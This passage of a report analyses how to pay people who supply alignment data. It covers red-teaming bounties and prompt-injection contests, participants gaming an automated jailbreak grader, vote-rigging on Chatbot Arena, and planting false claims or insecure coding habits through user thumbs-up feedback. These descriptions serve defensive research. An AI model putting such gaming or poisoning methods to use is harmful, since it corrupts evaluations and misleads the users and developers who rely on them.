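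Cruder tactics, however, need less knowledge. A company can overstate how many users it represents, and someone who wants a stricter chatbot can always choose the stricter answer. How much these tactics matter depends mainly on the size of the pool. Among 1,000 people, one person who reports 10 instead of 8 moves the average by 0.002 points, and a hundred who do so together move it by 0.2. A developer with a large pool can therefore get much of the protection it needs by limiting how many labels each verified person supplies and watching for coordinated groups. Using the median or VCG payments is more useful when a few organisations decide together how a model should behave.

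### Contributors who want to damage the model

Strategyproof methods assume that contributors want a model they would like to use, but a saboteur wants a bad one and may be willing to pay a VCG charge to get it.

The more relevant defence is robust training, which aims to learn a good model even if some of the data has been deliberately corrupted. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe several such methods, some of which assume that an attacker has reversed a certain fraction of the preference labels. Another, by Mandal and colleagues, also allows for changes to the answers. None of these methods requires knowing why the data is wrong.

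Robust training needs most of the data to be sound, but strategic contributors may distort most of it. When the developer averaged the five reports on strictness, all five people had a reason to adjust their reports, so there was no honest majority to learn from. When a few contributors are hostile and the rest are strategic, the developer needs a rule that limits the damage from the hostile ones and gives the others little reason to exaggerate.

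Using the median limits how far a minority of saboteurs can move the result. If two saboteurs join the five honest people and each report 10, the median rises from 5 to 6, while the average rises to 6.4. Six saboteurs would outnumber the honest people and raise the median to 10. Saboteurs who can open extra accounts may easily reach that number, so the median protects the model only if the developer also checks identities.

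## Rewarding red-teaming findings

Most of the payment rules so far deal with reports that a developer can't check. A red-teaming finding is easier to verify, because the developer can rerun the submitted prompt and see whether the model misbehaves. The developer still has to decide whether the attack is new, how much harm it could do, who found it first and what the finder may tell other people.

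Even the rerun needs care, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. An attack with a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 tries, so a developer that pays for any single success will often pay for attacks that succeeded by luck. OpenAI (2026), which opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March, accepts attacks that hijack a user's AI agent only if they work at least half of the time. If a developer applies this threshold to ten reruns, an attack that works 20% of the time has only a 3% chance of passing, and one that works 70% of the time has a 95% chance.

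### What a variant earns

Suppose a developer pays $100 for each accepted finding. A variant of a known attack costs the red-teamer $5 in time, so she keeps $95. A new kind of attack costs her $80 to find, so she keeps $20. If the developer pays a tenth as much for variants, she keeps $5 from each and earns more from each new kind of attack.

A red-teamer who keeps $20 for finding a new kind of attack and $5 for writing a variant of a known one earns more per finding from the new kind. But in the time it takes to find it, she could write 16 variants and keep $80. To make the new kind pay better per hour, the developer has to pay less than $6.25 per variant or reduce the reward for each further variant of the same attack. If each variant earns a tenth of the one before, the first pays $10 and the second pays $1, which is less than the $5 it costs to write.

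### What real programmes have paid for

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks from 324 US crowdworkers. Most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations they completed, so their pay didn't depend on the novelty, severity or success of their attacks. The workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks.

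Public competitions usually pay for results. In HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest with ten challenges, a prompt succeeded if it made the model output a set phrase or a hidden key. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) reports 600,000 prompts from 2,800 people. *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* (2025) describes the published practice data, which lists each prompt with the model's reply, the target text and whether the attack worked. A computer can judge exactly whether a prompt succeeded, but a prompt can succeed by making the model print a harmless phrase.

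Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, held a month-long challenge in spring 2025. Participants tried to make AI agents break their rules in 44 simulated settings, such as shopping or handling medical records. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the prizes rewarded the number of successful attacks, speed and being first to break a model. An AI judge made the initial decisions, and experts from government AI safety institutes heard appeals.

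A later Gray Swan contest asked for attacks hidden in material that an agent reads, such as emails or web pages. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, submitted 67,634 for judging and succeeded 8,648 times. These contests now recur every few months. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) announces a three-week public bounty with large prizes, which several AI companies are jointly sponsoring.

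Companies' own bounties have mostly asked for universal jailbreaks, which are much harder to find. A universal jailbreak is a single method of getting past a model's safeguards that works on nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bounty that Anthropic ran through the bounty platform HackerOne. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. Each report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of ten test questions the model answered. None of the 113 reports got sufficiently detailed answers to all ten.

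Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public challenge held that February. The company offered $10,000 to the first person to get the model to answer all eight of the challenge's questions, and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. Four entrants got all eight answers, and Anthropic judged that only one had used a clearly universal method. It also paid the two who had won neither prize, bringing the total to $55,000.

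The table compares what these programmes spent, excluding staff and computing costs. The first row relies on the workers' own claim that about 35% of their attacks succeeded.

| Programme | Participants | Prizes or pay | Results | Cost per result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers, 2022 | 324 | About $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation | About 13,600 successes | About $4 to $5 |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Nearly 2,000 | $171,800 | Over 62,000 successes | About $2.80 |
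| Gray Swan, late 2025 | 464 | $40,000 | 8,648 successes | About $4.60 |
| Anthropic's invited bounty | 183 active | $95,000 | 113 reports, none complete | About $840 |
| Anthropic's public challenge, 2025 | 339 | $55,000 | 4 complete answers | $13,750 |

The payments averaged about $20 per estimated hour of work in the invited bounty and $15 in the public challenge, where most participants earned nothing. As safeguards improve, weaknesses take longer to find, so the same prize pays less per hour. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on a newer Anthropic system and found one high-risk weakness. Even a $25,000 prize for that finding would average about $14 an hour across all the red-teamers.

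Prizes for jailbreaks have risen. Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for each verified universal jailbreak of an unreleased safeguard. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered the same amount, but only to the first person to succeed, with $10,000 for the first team to get answers to all ten questions using several prompts. OpenAI (2026) doubled its top reward to $50,000 in July and made the programme permanent. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

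### Many variants of one finding

Some of Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers reused a single sentence, changing only two words. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to the payment scheme, since workers earned more by finishing more tasks per hour. Paying only for success doesn't prevent this. The spring 2025 Gray Swan contest rewarded the total number of successful attacks, and one template, with only the request changed, worked on 58% of the tested behaviours for one model. The organisers later built a test set from the results and kept at most five attacks for each combination of model and behaviour, which left 4,700 of the 62,000 successful attacks.

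Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates with a digital fingerprint of the text, which catches only exact copies, so a contributor can get around it by adding a comma. The spring contest's researchers had a better method, but they used it in their analysis, not to set prizes. They clustered attacks with similar meanings, using a similarity threshold of 0.9, much as Burnat and Davidson group near-identical data before valuing it. A developer could pay the full reward for the first attack in a cluster and progressively less for each later one.

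Mistaken matches can cost honest contributors money. In the $100 example, if the developer mistakes one in four new kinds of attack for variants, the average reward for a new kind falls to $77.50, less than the $80 it costs to find one. Contributors would then stop looking for new kinds. A person should therefore review any finding the software flags as a variant before the developer cuts its reward, at least if the finder objects.

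Similar wording is also only a rough sign that two attacks exploit the same weakness. Under the rules of Anthropic's bounty for ordinary software flaws, as of May 2026, several flaws with one underlying cause earn a single bounty. Engineers can often trace a software flaw to particular lines of code, but a model's weakness rarely has such a clear location. A developer could instead train its safeguards on the first attack and see whether the second still works. If it doesn't, the second was probably a variant of the first, unless the retrained safeguards are so broad that they block unrelated attacks too.

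The same rules pay only the first person to report a flaw, and only if Anthropic can reproduce it. This stops a contributor from passing a finding to friends so that each can claim the reward, but it also makes honest searching riskier. Suppose three people independently spend $80 each finding the same new attack, and each has an equal chance of being first. With a $100 reward, each receives $33 on average and so loses $47. The developer would have to raise the reward to $240 to cover their costs, or tell people which areas others are already searching.

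Contributors must also trust the developer when it says it already knew about a flaw. Anthropic warns in its rules that it will probably close reports about one kind of weakness in its coding tool as duplicates, because a broader fix is under way. A dated internal record that an outside referee can inspect would make these decisions easier to accept.

Another way to discourage copies is to make people compete to improve on a finding. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest that paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt for each challenge. A rival could take the prize with a shorter prompt, but nobody could profit from submitting longer copies. A shorter prompt may still be a variant of a known attack, though, so this rule rewards shortening an existing attack as much as finding a new one.

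### Attacks that fool the judge

The clearest evidence of gaming comes from Anthropic's invited bounty. Its automated grader listed the details an unguarded model typically gives when asked each dangerous question, then awarded points for each of those details in the submitted answer. An answer counted if it earned at least half of the unguarded model's average score.

Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants had mainly exploited this grading. Some reworded a dangerous question until it was nearly harmless, and others earned points through volume by getting the model to write very long answers. The researchers believe many high-scoring answers were much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggested. Nine reports passed the half-score mark on more than six questions, but when the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model would give, no report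 passed on more than five.

The payment rule may have encouraged this. Participants got paid as soon as they reached half the detail, so they had little reason to look for a stronger attack, much as annotators ease off once they expect to pass. For most of the programme, participants also learned which answers had passed and could resubmit once. This feedback helps honest red-teamers, but it also shows people how to satisfy the grader.

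In a later automated test of its safeguards, Anthropic added a second check, in which a model had to confirm that the answer addressed the original harmful question. Dziemian and colleagues use a stricter check for AI agents. In 39 of their 41 scenarios, a program checks whether the agent took the harmful action, such as making a particular payment, so extra text can't substitute for the action. In most scenarios, an AI judge also scores the agent's final message from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it hides the attack from the user. A pass requires more than 7. The researchers chose this threshold from experience in earlier contests and didn't tune it on this one.

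Automated graders also make errors that hurt honest participants. In the public challenge, Anthropic's grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall, and 10% for one question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader properly would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. The company regraded the work of the two people who had narrowly missed the final level.

Appeals to human experts help with wrongful rejections like these, but nobody appeals when the judge wrongly accepts their own finding, so the developer also needs to review a sample of accepted findings. Suppose a worthless submission costs $5 to write and earns $100 if the automated judge accepts it. If the only penalty is losing that payment, the developer has to review at least 95% of accepted findings to make cheating unprofitable. If a cheat also forfeits $1,000 in unpaid earlier rewards, reviewing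 about 9% is enough, provided that reviewers recognise worthless findings.

Reviewers may not always agree on whether an attack succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers rate the success of 1,000 red-teaming attacks. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the reviewers' agreement was 0.32, rising to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. The crowdworkers may also have lacked the knowledge to tell whether a model's weapons instructions were accurate. At that level of agreement, it would be unfair to take away someone's earnings based on one reviewer's judgment, so the decision should require at least two reviewers with expertise in the subject.

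### Exaggerated severity

If rewards rise with severity, contributors gain by making a finding sound worse than it is. Suppose a developer pays $500, $2,000, $8,000 or $32,000 for four levels of severity. Moving a finding up one level quadruples its reward, so contributors may earn more by writing a persuasive report than by doing further research.

Some programmes reduce the problem by excluding minor findings. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty doesn't pay for getting a model to be rude or to repeat information that anyone can find with a search engine. Reports of harmful agent actions that its rules don't list must show plausible and material harm. According to a news summary, Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the top reward of $7,500 goes to severe, consistently reproducible findings that come with suggested fixes.

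A dispute in June 2026 shows how far judgments of severity can differ, although it involved no bounty. Amazon researchers reported getting past the safeguards of Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5 and getting it to identify software vulnerabilities. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But Katie Moussouris, a security expert who said Anthropic wasn't paying her, also thought the model had worked as intended, according to an article in *The Atlantic* that Willison (2026) quotes.

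Anthropic then proposed a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It scores four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily other people could find or obtain it

The total score places the jailbreak in one of five bands, each several times more serious than the one below. If the jailbreak adds nothing beyond what existing tools can do, Anthropic puts it in the lowest band regardless of the other scores. A developer can test whether it adds anything by giving the same task to weaker models, which makes it harder to exaggerate a finding.

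The scale is meant to guide how urgently companies respond, and it would need changes before being used to set rewards. A technique that is already public gets the full score for how easily others could obtain it. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, can score zero. If rewards followed the total score, a red-teamer could earn more by leaking her technique before reporting it. The first two scores are a better basis for payment. Because the developer saves money when it rates a finding as minor, an independent expert should settle disputes.

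### Findings held back for a better price

A red-teamer can also keep a finding to herself and wait for a larger reward. Suppose a bounty pays R now and she expects it to pay F later. If p is the probability that somebody else reports the attack or the developer fixes it first, waiting pays when

(1 − p) × F > R.

When OpenAI doubled its reward in July 2026, the higher amount also applied to GPT-5.5, which had been in the programme since April. Anyone who found a universal jailbreak in June and expected that increase would have had a higher expected payout by waiting to report it, as long as the chance of losing the reward in the meantime was below 50%. A developer could remove this incentive to wait by promising to pay earlier reporters the difference if it raises the reward within, say, a year.

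First-reporter rules discourage red-teamers from waiting to report a finding, because a rival may report it first. That risk is probably growing. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Anthropic is shortening its deadlines from 2027 because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same software flaw. The same may be true of jailbreaks. Nobody can count the findings that people keep secret, so there is little direct evidence on how common waiting is or which rules reduce it.

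Prizes for complete success give people another reason to delay reporting. Under OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the full reward required answers to all five test questions. Suppose someone has a method that works on four and thinks she has a 30% chance of solving the fifth before anybody else does. At the current reward of $50,000, waiting is worth $15,000 to her, so she will report the partial method only if she expects more than that for it. OpenAI may pay for partial success but decides how much afterwards. Anthropic's invitation-only bounty tied payment to the number of questions answered, which gave people a clearer reason to report partial results.

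Rules against bargaining don't stop researchers from silently waiting to disclose a flaw. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* forbids them from demanding payment as a condition of disclosure, but waiting involves no demand. A non-disclosure agreement can stop participants from publishing a finding but doesn't reveal that they have one.

Developers can at least make prompt reporting worthwhile by answering quickly. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports to its software bounty within three business days, but the bounty excludes jailbreaks, which go to a separate email address. In December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a researcher's complaint that the company doesn't answer emails about its models' weaknesses, including a jailbreak that still works. This is one person's account, but red-teamers who believe it have less reason to report findings to the company.

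## Rewarding volunteers and ordinary users

Many people contribute to alignment datasets without pay. Some volunteer for open projects, and others pick the better of two chatbot answers while using the chatbot for their own tasks. A developer can't dock their pay for careless work, but can offer them points, a place on a leaderboard, public credit or free use of a model.

### OpenAssistant's volunteers

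The OpenAssistant project worked with volunteers to build an openly available alignment dataset. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 people completed over 625,000 tasks. They wrote roughly 153,000 messages in 35 languages, playing both the user and the chatbot, and the dataset includes about 461,000 quality ratings.

Writing opening questions was so popular with volunteers that the organisers chose by lottery which questions to continue, and 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations in the dataset contain only an opening question. Writing the chatbot's reply often required research, so it earned more points.

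Many of the points were awarded later and depended on other volunteers. A reply's author gained points if others ranked it highly and could lose them if others voted it down or marked it as spam. Under the published settings, each reply needed three reviews. Points counted towards daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. A separate "Trollboard" listed the people with the most down-votes and complaints, which helped a few moderators find the worst contributions among thousands.

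Deferred points give authors a reason to write replies that their peers will like, which may not be accurate. The guidelines called for reviewers to check facts, but checking takes time, and a quick vote looks the same as a careful one. A progress bar under the website's text box also encouraged longer messages, even though the guidelines advised against ranking replies by length.

Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that a small number of very active people supplied a large part of the dataset, so their interests and values are probably overrepresented. Of the 270 contributors who answered a survey, 89.1% were men, and the median age was 26. Spanish was one of the two dominant languages, largely because well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning had promoted the project. Some volunteers pasted in ChatGPT's answers even though no money was at stake. The organisers banned those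 they caught and searched for telltale phrases, but warn that some of this text probably remains.

Over 95% of the volunteers surveyed were glad to have taken part, although 41% found the tasks repetitive. The organisers recruited respondents through the project's chat server, so people who had lost interest were less likely to answer.

### What later projects changed

Later projects have mostly asked less of each person. On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, visitors type their own questions and get answers from two unnamed models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how they can vote for either answer, call a tie or reject both, and how the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Visitors use the models for free, and their votes give the site comparisons based on questions that people wanted answered. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM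 Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) reports that one of the site's public datasets, Arena Human Preference 140K, contains comparisons from April to July 2025.

The French government's *compar:IA* uses the same kind of blind comparison to collect preferences in French, and tries to make taking part as easy as possible. Its makers also propose specialised versions for fields such as education and public administration, with selected participants, explicit consent and stricter access. These versions would be less open, but the organisers would know who is voting.

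*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that 3,603 annotators in five countries were paid $28 to $90 an hour to give their own opinions for the Community Alignment dataset. Nobody completed more than 249 conversations, so no one person could dominate the data. Few volunteer projects could afford these rates, but they could, at no cost, limit how much of each person's work enters the dataset.

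### What points, rank, credit and free access encourage

Points for finished tasks encourage people to finish more tasks. A volunteer with an hour to spare could rank 12 sets of replies carefully, at five minutes each, or 60 sets at a minute each. At 5 points a set, she earns 60 points for careful work and 300 for rushing. Deferring points corrects this only if later reviews catch careless work and she loses more points than she gained by rushing.

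Leaderboards mainly motivate people near the top, since someone in 4,000th place has little to gain from another hour's work. They probably concentrate work further among a few people. They also turn volunteers into rivals. If contributors review each other's replies, they can improve their own positions by voting down a competitor's good reply. Assigning reviews at random and requiring several per reply makes this harder.

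Public credit can keep people involved. In an experiment on the German-language Wikipedia, Jana Gallus (2017) gave purely symbolic awards to randomly chosen newcomers, which raised the number who stayed active by about 20%. But contributors can stay active without being accurate. OpenAssistant named every contributor who wanted to be acknowledged, so readers can't use its list to judge the quality of anyone's work.

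Free access attracts people with real questions but gives them no reason to vote carefully. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) makes this point about Chatbot Arena. Visitors already have both answers before they can vote, and although voting reveals the models' names, a random vote reveals them too.

Zhao and colleagues tested how much careless voting could matter by replacing 10% of the votes in a set of 55,000 with random ones. Two of the three models they checked moved five places in the ranking, one up and one down, and the third didn't move. Nobody knows what share of real voters are careless, and it's hard to find out because honest people disagree so much. When four committed students rated answers to open-ended questions, their agreement never exceeded 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhao and colleagues suggest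 asking voters for written reasons, which might make them think harder or abstain. This would presumably also drive some voters away.

### When small payments backfire

Adding a small payment can reduce effort. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini gave Israeli students a 50-question test. Students with no bonus got about 28 answers right. Those offered a tenth of a shekel per right answer, a few US cents, got about 23, while those offered a full shekel got about 35. In a second experiment, teenagers collecting for charity raised about a third less when they were offered 1% of what they collected than when they were unpaid.

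The usual explanation is crowding out, in which a payment makes people see the task as a badly paid job instead of a favour or a challenge. In 1999, Edward Deci and colleagues reviewed 128 experiments and found that people who expected a tangible reward for an interesting task tended to be less willing to continue it once the reward stopped. Praise tended to have the opposite effect.

Crowding out isn't universal, though. Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008) offered Swedish students about $7 to become blood donors. The share of women who agreed fell from 52% to 30%, but the share of men didn't change significantly. When participants could give the money to charity instead, the women's share recovered. A 2013 review by Nicola Lacetera and colleagues found that nearly all the rewards tested in real blood drives increased donations.

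None of these studies measured how carefully people compare chatbot answers, but they suggest that paying 2 cents for a comparison that takes 20 cents' worth of effort is a poor idea. The payment doesn't cover the effort, and it may put off people who would have done the comparison for free. A project that can't afford proper pay would probably do better with thanks, credit or a donation to charity. Any cash payment also attracts people who come only for the money, and paid projects have to deal with their guessing and extra accounts.

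### Estimating care from two unequal models

Gold questions don't suit user feedback, so Cai and Li propose checking users with pairs of answers from two models, one known to be better than the other. Careful users should choose the better model's answer more often, while people who click at random should choose each model's answer half the time.

In their model, the probability that a user chooses the stronger model's answer is

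1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2),

where μ is the probability that a fully careful user would choose it, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who always guesses to 1 for someone who always judges carefully. The developer can estimate μ by having experts judge a few dozen pairs.

Suppose a careful user picks the stronger model with probability μ = 0.74, as was the case for one pair of models in the paper. Over 50 comparisons, a careful user picks the stronger model 37 times on average and a guesser 25 times. If the developer keeps everyone who picks it at least 32 times, it rejects about 4% of careful users and accepts about 3% of guessers. Cai and Li use an iterative algorithm instead of a fixed cutoff. It alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness varies across all users, until both estimates settle.

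The researchers tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. A reward model made the careful choices, and the rest were random clicks. They then trained a chatbot on either all the comparisons or only those from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. The table shows how often the trained chatbot beat the untrained one. The last column shows what filtering could achieve if the developer knew how attentive each user really was.

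| Probability that a careful user picks the stronger model | All users | Filtered by estimate | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

As expected, filtering didn't help when the models were equally good. But if the gap in quality is very large, the rejected answers are too poor to teach the chatbot much, and real users would have to read them.

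The method's main weakness is that it assumes μ is the same for everyone. Suppose a careful user prefers short, plain answers, which the weaker model gives, so she picks the stronger model only 30% of the time. The formula can't produce a figure below 50%, so the algorithm treats her as a guesser and the filter discards her votes. A developer could notice this case, because a guesser would very rarely pick the stronger model as few as 15 times in 50. A careful user who finds the two models equally useful is harder to tell from a guesser, because both split their choices evenly.

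Votes alone can't distinguish a careful user with a μ of 0.6 from a mostly careless one with an attentiveness of 0.2 and a μ of 1, because both produce the same pattern. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking their prompts into account. Both would help if the developer could tell from a prompt which model suits the user, but then it would already know much of what it wanted to learn from the vote.

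Shortcuts cause the opposite error, because someone who always picks the longer answer will look very attentive if the stronger model usually writes longer ones. Cai and Li also suggest rewarding attentive users with points or badges. That seems riskier than filtering, because users who want a badge could try to guess which answer came from the stronger model and choose it regardless of which one they prefer.

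### Manipulating public votes

It is fairly easy to guess which model wrote an answer. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) could tell with over 95% accuracy whether an answer came from a particular model. A company could use this to vote for its own model on Chatbot Arena, and it has a reason to, because a high place there is valuable publicity.

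In simulations based on 1.7 million past votes, moving a leading model by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 dishonest votes. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. But the website chooses which models appear, so a manipulator would have to submit about 206,000 prompts to get enough chances to vote. Huang and colleagues estimated the cost at about $440 if the site had no defences.

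*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient way to rig votes. The Bradley-Terry formula scores all the models together, so a vote between two rivals can also affect a third model's position. By exploiting this effect with every vote, the researchers could improve some models' rankings with only hundreds of votes.

People can manipulate a leaderboard even with honest votes, by choosing prompts that favor one model. In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues added up to 10,000 votes to a set of about 100,000. Dishonest votes raised a model by up to 20 places, and honest votes raised one by up to 15 when the prompts were in a language in which that model did well. Combining selected prompts with extra copies of other models raised a model by 45 places in one case. The number of votes required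 grows roughly in proportion to the dataset, so manipulating a site with 5 million votes would take about 50 times as many.

Far fewer votes can change the ranking when the top models are close. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing as little as 0.003% of the votes, or 3 in 100,000, could change which model came first. Those votes were chosen with hindsight as the most influential, so the figure doesn't show how easily an outsider could overturn a narrow lead.

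All these results come from simulations. Chatbot Arena's operators told Huang and colleagues that they knew of no real attempts to manipulate its rankings. The site already had bot detection and limits on voting, and its operators were adding logins and more tests to tell people from bots. Zhao and colleagues did get a bot past the site's checks in October 2024, though they cast only tied votes to avoid distorting the rankings.

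Other defences have worked only partly. Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards votes for a model that the current scores make a clear underdog. Their best vote-rigging methods still raised a model by at least six places, and the filter would also discard honest votes for underdogs. A test for unusual voting patterns caught crude manipulators but missed most of those who mixed in ordinary votes. Huang and colleagues tried publishing slightly inaccurate scores, so that they could detect anyone who copied the public ranking to look normal. This catches more manipulators, but it also misleads everyone who consults the ranking.

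Fleisig and colleagues suggest countering selected prompts by grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. Checking voters' honesty wouldn't help, because their votes are honest. They also tried to limit the effect of added copies by giving more weight to wins by strong models. This cut the largest possible rise from 15 places to 8, although the average rise grew slightly.

### Planting false claims with thumbs-up feedback

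User votes can do more damage when they train a chatbot than when they only rank it. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who, like an ordinary user, could only write prompts and rate the answers. They trained a small open model on 2,000 pieces of feedback, 200 of them from the attacker. The model then chose a false claim about an invented animal in 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%, and its general test scores barely changed.

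A larger pool of honest feedback gave little protection. With false financial news, 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false claim 73% of the time, compared with 34% before. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the hostile examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback is mostly about other topics. So one person among a thousand, who would hardly affect an average, may still influence what the model learns about a narrow topic that few others rate.

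The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Even with 5,000 hostile examples out of 10,000, it repeated the false facts only 16% of the time. Insecure programming habits were easier to plant and appeared in 60% of its solutions. With direct preference optimisation, the false claim about the animal appeared in only 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model, and commercial developers may have safeguards that the researchers couldn't test.

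Users can also reward bad behaviour without planning an attack. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) shows a real conversation in which someone praised a chatbot for answers that broke its safety rules. The praise was probably sincere, but a developer who trained on it would make the chatbot less safe.

Hillel and colleagues leave defences to future research. If 100 examples are enough to plant a claim, counting at most five ratings per topic from each verified person would force an attacker to control 20 accounts. Taking the median of several people's ratings would also help, but users write their own prompts, so most answers have only one rater. Before training on highly rated answers, the developer could show a sample of them to other people, starting with topics where a few accounts gave most of the high ratings.

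## Testing a payment scheme before relying on it

A developer can find many of a payment rule's weaknesses before using it to pay anyone. The cheapest test uses labels the developer already has. The developer changes some of them to imitate a dishonest contributor, recalculates everyone's pay, and checks whether the changed labels would have earned more than the originals.

In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021) tested payment schemes on nearly 11,000 grades that students in an algorithms course had given each other's work over four semesters. They replaced one student's grades at a time, for example with top marks for everyone or with grades closer to the usual one, and compared her place in the pay ranking before and after. Students could often gain under the simplest rules, which paid for matching a classmate's grade or for being close to the average.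 The Peer Truth Serum resisted this manipulation much better.

Burrell and Schoenebeck also simulated a class of 100 with between 10 and 90 dishonest students, because changing the grades one student gives can't reveal a strategy that works only when many people use it. Under all but one of the leading rules, once most of the class gave everyone top marks, a student earned more by joining them than by grading honestly.

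For preference comparisons, a developer should at least try always choosing the first answer, always choosing the longer one, and copying a chatbot's choices. The developer should run each strategy for one contributor, then a quarter of them, then half. Burnat and Davidson similarly test payments based on data value by simulating cheats. Such tests cover only the tricks the developer has thought of, and they rely on the assumption that the old labels are honest.

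### Whether better work earns more

A payment rule can make honesty the best choice on average and still pay individuals almost at random. Such a rule lacks what Burrell and Schoenebeck call measurement integrity, which is how reliably a contributor's pay reflects the quality of her reports. Their example is a student with an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F, who won't feel that she has received a B even though that is roughly her average outcome.

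Suppose two labellers each judge 50 comparisons under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which scores agreement with a peer on the same item minus agreement across different items. One labeller is right 80% of the time and the other 70%. Against peers who are right 80% of the time, the first averages 0.18 points per item and the second 0.12, so the rule favours the better labeller on average. But over only 50 items, the worse labeller will still earn more about 30% of the time by luck.

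In simulated classes of 500 honest students, most peer-prediction rules tracked grading quality worse than a simple rule that pays for closeness to the average grade. But that rule was among the easiest to exploit. Burrell and Schoenebeck found the best compromise by adding a statistical model that estimates how generous and how reliable each grader is. With one such rule, none of the dishonest strategies they simulated raised a student's rank on average.

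A developer can measure how closely pay follows accuracy in any pilot that includes items with known answers, by ranking contributors once by accuracy and once by pay. One useful figure is the share of contributor pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 if pay follows accuracy perfectly and about 0 if pay is random.

### How much direct checking a scheme is worth

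Noisy scores also make effort more expensive to buy. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, show this with two contributors who compete for one prize. An effort of e costs a contributor e², the quality of her work varies around e with a standard deviation of 1, and the scoring rule adds an error with standard deviation σ. To get both contributors to choose an effort of ξ, the developer needs a prize of

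4ξ × √(π(1 + σ²)),

or more if that wouldn't cover the cost of their effort. The correlation between score and quality is 1/√(1 + σ²), so halving the correlation doubles the prize.

Spot-check equivalence makes this easier to interpret by expressing it as the share of items a developer would have to check against perfect answers to motivate the same effort for the same money. A scheme rated at 50% motivates people as much as checking half of their work would. The developer can then compare the cost of that much checking with the cost of the extra labels that peer prediction needs.

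Xu and colleagues simulated 50 workers who each labelled 50 of 500 items, with five workers per item and more pay for higher-ranked workers. When everyone worked carefully on 60% of their items and guessed the rest, plain agreement pay and the Peer Truth Serum performed better than checking 60% of the items. Correlated Agreement performed about as well as checking slightly under 50%. All the schemes performed much worse when workers made little effort, because a careless peer's labels are a poor basis for judging someone else's. Correlated Agreement improved as each worker labelled more items.

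A developer can estimate the figure without known answers by adding random errors to one contributor's labels and measuring how far her score falls relative to the normal spread of scores. To do this, the developer has to assume what careless labels look like.

Paying people simply for agreeing does so well in the simulations because they assume that people report honestly. The rating therefore does not show that a scheme resists collusion. Xu and colleagues dispute the general claim by Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown that using peer prediction is worse than using spot checks alone, partly because the result assumes a payment formula fixed in advance. Xu and colleagues accept that shared cues people can pick up with little effort remain a serious problem.

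### What people did when paid this way

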